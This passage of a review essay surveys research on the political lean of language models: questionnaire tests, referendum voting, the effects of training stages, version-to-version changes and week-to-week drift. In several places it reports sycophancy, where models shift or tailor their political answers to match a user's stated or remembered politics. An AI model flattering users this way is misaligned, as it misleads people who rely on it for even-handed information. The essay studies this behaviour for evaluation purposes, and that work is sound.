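| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The progressive sentence moved the answers only about an eighth as far as the conservative one. Claiming to be a university researcher auditing AI made almost no difference, as one would expect if the models already answered as though a researcher were asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic.

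They explain the lopsided reaction as a ceiling effect. If the default answers already suit a left-leaning asker, the model has little reason or room to change them for a progressive Democrat. As evidence, they note that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for the Democrat. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should resist the conservative cue.

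This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on six models, and if the conservative sentence moves all of them to roughly the same position, those that start further left must shift more. This would also happen if the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play a role, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept is probably part of the explanation. There would also be a ceiling if the models leaned left for reasons unrelated to the asker.

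The question about what the asker wants to hear is better evidence for sycophancy, since no one has told the model anything about the asker's politics. But a model might name the answer it would have given anyway and attribute it to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, and caution that the replies may not reveal what produces the answers.

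They still call the default lean real, because all six models answer more like Democrats on all three questionnaires when nobody mentions politics. On the full Political Compass Test, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to 20, so a model that merely tended to agree would land slightly right of centre rather than left.

The researchers also tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a postal survey. On the 30 most divisive questions, the student made no difference, and the other two moved answers away from the Democrats by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The asker who claimed to be a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If models leaned left only because they were tailoring their answers to an assumed academic, their answers to the retiree should have shifted much more.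 More likely, models lean left by default for most askers and readily drop that lean for someone who claims to be conservative.

Models also respond differently to a user's stated politics than to a user's stated opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, varying the user's political label and opinion separately. Models that shifted their answers toward a stated opinion did not necessarily shift them toward a political label. When a user gave both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

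### Ordinary conversations

Few people start a chat by stating their party. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each, the user revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The systems differed widely on abortion. GPT took a position that matched each user's, while Google's Gemma refused to take one with anyone. Grok gave conservatives answers that fit their views but gave liberals centrist ones. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but it did not adopt those users' views.

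Neither a questionnaire with an anonymous asker nor *The Washington Post*'s test would detect any of this. Claude's pattern is also more a problem of even-handedness than of lean, because it gives users on one side answers that it does not give users on the other. The accommodation has limits, since five of the six systems gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their consistency on other topics is not due to an inability to flatter.

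*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, gives preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory was on.

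Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or around a tenth of a point on that scale. The slant was mostly in what the answers emphasised. The raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation to vote Democratic with it.

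This small effect is a reason not to read too much into the dramatic reversals in the questionnaire experiment, although the two numbers are not directly comparable. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's politics outright and chose the most divisive questions, while many of the Princeton questions are factual. The Princeton comparison may also miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The team expects that its figures may change as it refines the data and methods.

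### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Agreeing with a political principle does not commit anyone to a particular law. Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares the principles that models support with their votes on specific Swiss proposals. First, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire of 75 policy questions that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. Then nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, voted on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. In the main version, they saw the short official summary of each proposal in German and were told to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models to analyse.

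Swiss parties publish voting recommendations, so Barmettler could calculate how often a model agreed with each of six parties on both tests. He ordered the parties from left to right and correlated their position with the model's agreement. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right, and +1 means that it rises steadily. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums.

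Agreement on the referendums generally peaked in the centre, and no single model's correlation was statistically significant, so the positive number does not mean that the models voted with the right. Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte ("The Centre"). Between the two tests, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 for the centre-right FDP.

Grok 4.20 approved only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model only 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where it was the conservative one, so politics does not explain this pattern. Barmettler calls it aversion to change. It also affects the main result, because left-wing parties recommend yes to change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects everything will often disagree with them. The other six models did not differ significantly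 from an even split between yes and no, so a tendency to vote no cannot explain their results.

All eight models moved in the same direction, but eight is a small sample. The two tests also use different scales. Smartvote has four possible answers and scores "yes" and "rather yes" as close, while a ballot has no intermediate answers. Barmettler argues that this difference lowers agreement with every party without reversing the parties' order, and advises against reading much into the size of the drops.

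The tests also differ in subject matter, so concreteness may not be the only cause. Ceron et al. (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, found that larger models of that period took left-wing positions on welfare and the environment but right-wing ones on law and order, so changing the mix of topics alone could shift a model's apparent politics.

Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority's vote 98% of the time. Barmettler replies that memorizing the outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with. It could still do so indirectly, because if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that has memorized the results will look centrist. He found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referendums held after a model's release, but for the two models whose figures he gives, that check covers only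 eight later votes each.

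## What training does to the lean, and how it has changed across versions

To find out where a lean comes from, researchers can ask a model the same political questions before and after a stage of its training. Companies seldom release the intermediate versions of their leading chatbots, so most of this work uses smaller models that anyone can download.

### From base model to chatbot

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families with their instruction-tuned versions, and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. The 11 models responded to three versions of each statement, including one rewritten to express the opposite politics, each with ten different introductions. Most answers were free text, which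 a smaller language model labelled as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

For each political side, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that disagreed with that side's statements from the share that agreed. They then combined the two results:

lean = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a net agreement of 0.4 with the left. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.2, and its lean is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score zero, so a habit of agreeing cannot by itself produce a lean on this measure.

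In all three families, the instruction-tuned versions were to the left of their base models. No model was clearly on the right, and the most left-leaning were only about halfway to the end of the scale. The base models averaged close to zero, but their answers were unstable. One Llama base model scored moderately left under one introduction and far to the right under another. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence of neutrality, as it was for the base models in Rozado's 2024 study. The tuned models stayed on the left under different introductions, so their position is much more certain than how far they moved from their base models.

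The measured lean also depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey, while GPT-4 was near the centre on both. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference to the Political Compass Test's loaded statements, which survey designers try to avoid.

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot does not show which stage of training caused the difference, so Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran the stages themselves on four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They saved copies during training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

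Instruction tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written tasks and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. Of the examples that touched on the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political views. A model can apparently pick up a stance from a general habit of agreeing, or caution from the older chatbot whose answers it copies.

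Preference training came next. The team used three methods: PPO, which is RLHF with a separate reward model, and DPO and SimPO, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These were the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
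| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That fits DPO's increases in support, but 0.27 is not negligible compared with the 0.38 from instruction tuning. They also conclude more broadly that instruction tuning sets most of a model's stance and that preference training usually changes it less, which still seems reasonable for these models.

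They suspected that the preference data gave little political signal because preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in features such as length and tone. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. With these pairs, DPO considerably strengthened stances the model already leaned towards, and moved it part of the way towards stances it did not. PPO still hardly changed the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration, because the method penalises a model for departing from its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

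### Whether a left lean is inevitable

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Developers treat harmlessness as avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. Hagendorff draws on moral psychology research which holds that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines cover harm and fairness but not the other three.

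Hagendorff argues that training models to be honest also pushes them left, because an honest model accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. He cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training reward models for truthfulness increased their left lean. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against making AI harmless and honest.

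The argument from honesty holds only for questions that facts can answer. Even complete evidence on deterrence would not settle whether the state should execute murderers. Avoiding harm does not always favour the left either. Opponents of abortion regard it as a grave harm, and many gun owners believe that guns prevent harm. Developers who train for harmlessness must still decide which harms count and how much, and if those decisions produce the lean, different ones could change it.

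Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like a counterexample to Hagendorff's argument, since only 7% of its answers in *The Washington Post*'s test were exclusively left-leaning. Hagendorff would probably reply that such neutrality can go too far, and Gemini was the only model in that test to offer an argument for wars of conquest. But on ordinary policy disputes, a model can present both sides without saying anything false or dangerous. His argument is a good reason to expect some left lean on particular questions, but it gives little reason to think that a general lean is unavoidable.

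There are at least three other explanations, and they can all be partly true:

- **Training data.** The experiments with WildChat and Alpaca show that ordinary instruction data can change a model's stance even when nobody chose it for its values. Base models may also have absorbed a lean that their erratic answers conceal.
- **Raters' preferences.** OpenAI's early tuned models resembled the liberal, educated people who had rated answers for the company, as Santurkar and colleagues found. Yet the public preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined contained little political contrast for a model to learn from. The companies' private data could be different.
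- **Deliberate steering.** Developers can certainly move a model on purpose, as Rozado did with LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. Gab's Arya landed in the most right-wing category of Pew's political quiz when Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested it. Neither case shows that OpenAI or Google steered their models.

Brookings, an American think tank, also tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. It runs on the AI search engine Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but it still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Restricting a chatbot's sources seems to have much less effect than retraining the underlying model.

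### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Developers can also train models directly for even-handedness. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, using about 1,000 prompts on controversial topics. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the model earned more reward for helpful answers and less for refusals or heavy hedging.

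The other half asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Gemini then rated the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A balanced answer, rated 3, earned 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 points and a strongly slanted one 1 point. The researchers multiplied these points by 0, 1 or 3 depending on how helpful the answer was, so a balanced answer could earn up to 12 points but earned none if it was unhelpful.

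Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores keeps the model from earning a high reward by doing well on only one of them. Otherwise, it could score well on balance by avoiding every question, or on helpfulness by writing enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user named.

Phan and colleagues checked the result on requests unlike those used in training by running Anthropic's public even-handedness test, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. They also measured lean by asking models to choose between pairs of US policy proposals, then placing the models on an axis with American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

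| Model | Lean on the policy axis | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | −8.1 | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | −5.0 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | 53% |

Qwen became almost perfectly even-handed while its policy choices stayed on the Democratic side. Grok's policy choices were closest to the middle of the axis, but it had the worst even-handedness score. A company could therefore fix one of these properties without changing the other much. The exact positions on the axis should be read with some caution because a Llama model simulated the politicians' choices.

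A system prompt was less effective than training. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on political balance that Anthropic uses on its website and asked it to praise and criticise 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The instructions raised its score for using similar rhetoric about both sides from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%, as many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. The trained Qwen model scored 62% for similar rhetoric and 95% for helpfulness. Qwen had an advantage on this test because the judges in training and testing used the same list of manipulation techniques, but its result on Anthropic's test shows that the improvement was not limited to those techniques.

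### Successive versions

Measuring how the lean has changed requires giving the same test to successive versions of a model. Scores from different studies cannot be used for this, because the wording, the format and the treatment of refusals usually change along with the model.

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning right"?*, gave an adapted Political Compass Test to several versions of ChatGPT more than 3,000 times. The newer versions were still left-libertarian but had moved significantly to the right. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, OpenAI labelled the tested versions 0613 and 1106, after their dates in June and November 2023. The study therefore covers less than five months of development in 2023.

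GPT-3.5 moved more than GPT-4. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* mentions that models may pick up their users' opinions. But a fixed version does not learn from its conversations, so users could have influenced later versions only if OpenAI used their chats or ratings to train those versions.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It used dated versions of the models so that unannounced updates could not affect the results. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still had progressive profiles on personality tests.

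A move towards the centre may reflect greater caution rather than new positions. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral. They drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version, and also became more hedged. If a left-leaning model qualifies its answers more, their average moves right even if the model never makes a right-wing argument.

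Refusals can also make versions hard to compare. In the Brookings tests, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer, while Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often and sometimes said its choice was arbitrary, so comparing their questionnaire scores would reveal little about whether their politics had changed.

Other evidence gives less reason to expect a general move to the right. Rozado retested leading models on four questionnaires in 2025 and still found them left of centre, with Grok 3 closest to the middle. Brookings found no meaningful shift among the mainstream chatbots except Grok. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, and six moved in each direction. OpenAI reports lower bias scores for GPT-5, but its test does not measure lean alone. The clearest evidence of a rightward trend comes from questionnaires given to OpenAI's models, but a later model,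 GPT-5.5, gave more exclusively left-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test.

Grok has changed more visibly. In July 2025 it named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Elon Musk promised to fix the "idiotic response". The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings cites a *New York Times* comparison in which Grok's answers moved right on more than half the questions between May and July. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

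Later results are just as mixed. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play scenarios and placed seven on the left. Grok averaged slightly right of centre, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that the average was not statistically different from zero. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations with two releases of Grok and found that the releases differed in which users they gave a position to and in what that position was. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first two answers. His data cannot show why the releases differed, but Musk's public intervention makes it plausible that deliberate adjustment was part of the reason.

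Newer models are often larger, so an effect of size could be mistaken for a trend over time. Exler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Means Left* that political bias increases with model size. Faulborn and colleagues found little difference between the larger and smaller tuned models in the Llama and Falcon families. However, they tested only models with 7 to 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they could have missed an effect that appears over a wider range.

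Even-handedness has not improved steadily either. Phan and colleagues also ran their matched-subject test on older models. In the table, "similar rhetoric" means that the model wrote about both sides in comparable ways. "Helpfulness" is the average quality of its answers, so a model that gave both sides equally poor answers would score low.

| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
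| GPT-4 | 28% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 30% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| Grok 3 | 30% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 on both measures, but its successors kept only part of that improvement. Claude 3 Opus wrote about the two sides more similarly than later Claude models did, largely because it was often unhelpful to both. Grok improved and then got worse.

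Scores on Anthropic's test have less room to rise, since most leading models already score around 90% or higher. Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Phan and colleagues measured 90% for Opus 4.7, which means twice the share of failed pairs. This doesn't show that Claude got worse, because the two tests used different graders and only Anthropic's included a system prompt asking for balance. The same differences affect the comparison of how many answers included opposing perspectives, which was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 42% for Opus 4.7.

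### Changes within weeks

A model can change between two tests while keeping the same name. Vasilyev (2026) measured this in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, using the ordinary chat websites of Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden from −5 (very harmful to the United States in the long term) to +5 (very beneficial).

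All five chatbots gave positive average ratings to the actions of Obama and Biden and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. These averages are a poor measure of lean, because Claude helped to choose the actions and some descriptions were hardly neutral, such as "downplaying of the virus" for Trump's pandemic response. But every chatbot received the same descriptions each day, so the ratings can still be compared over time.

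When Vasilyev repeated a question to Claude or Gemini on the same day, the model's scores differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points. After 25 days, they differed by 0.46 to 0.62. Much of the increase appeared within one day, probably because he changed the order of the actions daily. Drift over the rest of the month added only about a tenth of a point. Switching to another company's chatbot generally changed the score more than waiting 25 days.

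Sudden changes were more serious. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The average strength of the chatbot's ratings fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale. Almost the only visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.

Claude Opus 5 also became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of the actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. It returned to normal on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Anyone who tested Opus 5 only on one of those days could have mistaken the temporary change for its usual politics, and might then have attributed to Opus 5.5 a shift that came from the timing of the test.

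Other researchers have seen similar jumps. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes the work of a team that collected more than 16 million answers from language models during the 2024 US election season. Vasilyev notes that the team found both gradual drift and abrupt changes, only some of which coincided with known updates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends daily or weekly monitoring because researchers usually cannot question the old version of a chatbot once a company has changed it.
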